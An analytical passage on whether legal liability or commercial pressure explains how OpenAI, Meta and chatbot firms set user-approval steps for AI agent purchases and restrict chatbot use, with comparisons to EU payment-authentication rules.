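OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) gives the reasons for the first two, and Meta's claims for Muse come from its *Introducing Muse*. The clearest legal reason in OpenAI's documents is the rule about advice that requires a licence, which appears in its usage policies and did not change how ChatGPT answers.

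A company's stated reasons for adding an approval step are weak evidence of its motives, since lawyers would advise against admitting that the step was meant to shift blame to customers. The same step can also both protect users and shift blame, because a record of each approval helps a user prove fraud and the company prove consent.

Timing is better evidence, and it fits poorly with a legal explanation. OpenAI's agents already asked users before making purchases in early 2025, a year before California barred the autonomy defence and well before the bills on rogue agents. OpenAI now plans to relax that check, although its legal risks have grown since then. The choice of where to run agents also fits poorly. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave companies a reason to run agents in the user's own browser, yet OpenAI and Meta both launched agents on remote machines within two months. The companies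 had probably settled the design before the ruling, and an always-on agent needs a machine that stays on.

Commercial pressure explains the move toward agent-like AI more easily than liability law does. Desai and Riedl cite an estimate of more than $400 billion for the AI agent market, and a report that only 2% of American households pay for generative AI, compared with 25% for streaming. Developers hope that customers will pay more for software that finishes a job. Each required approval leaves a little of the job to the user, so a company that removes one gains a selling point immediately, while any lawsuit may take years.

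The best evidence that legal pressure changed a major product comes from chatbots. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. A judge had let the Garcia family's claims proceed five months earlier. OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Bad publicity and new legislation were also pushing both companies toward these changes, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. The changes affected who could use a chatbot and how, but not whether it advised or acted.

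Most other responses to a specific rule have been local or superficial. Slingshot blocked its therapy app in Illinois, and Earkick changed a label. Neither company is known to have rebuilt its product for the whole country.

Payments may soon provide a better test of the law's influence. European Union rules generally require two proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. Exceptions include some small and regular payments. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. American law has no such general requirement, so OpenAI's check on every Wallet purchase in the United States is largely a choice by OpenAI or its partners. Meta's separate approvals in Britain are harder to interpret, because payment law would require some form of approval for many of those purchases anyway. If OpenAI lets American users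 approve a month of shopping in advance but keeps asking Europeans about each order, the law will be the most likely reason for the difference.
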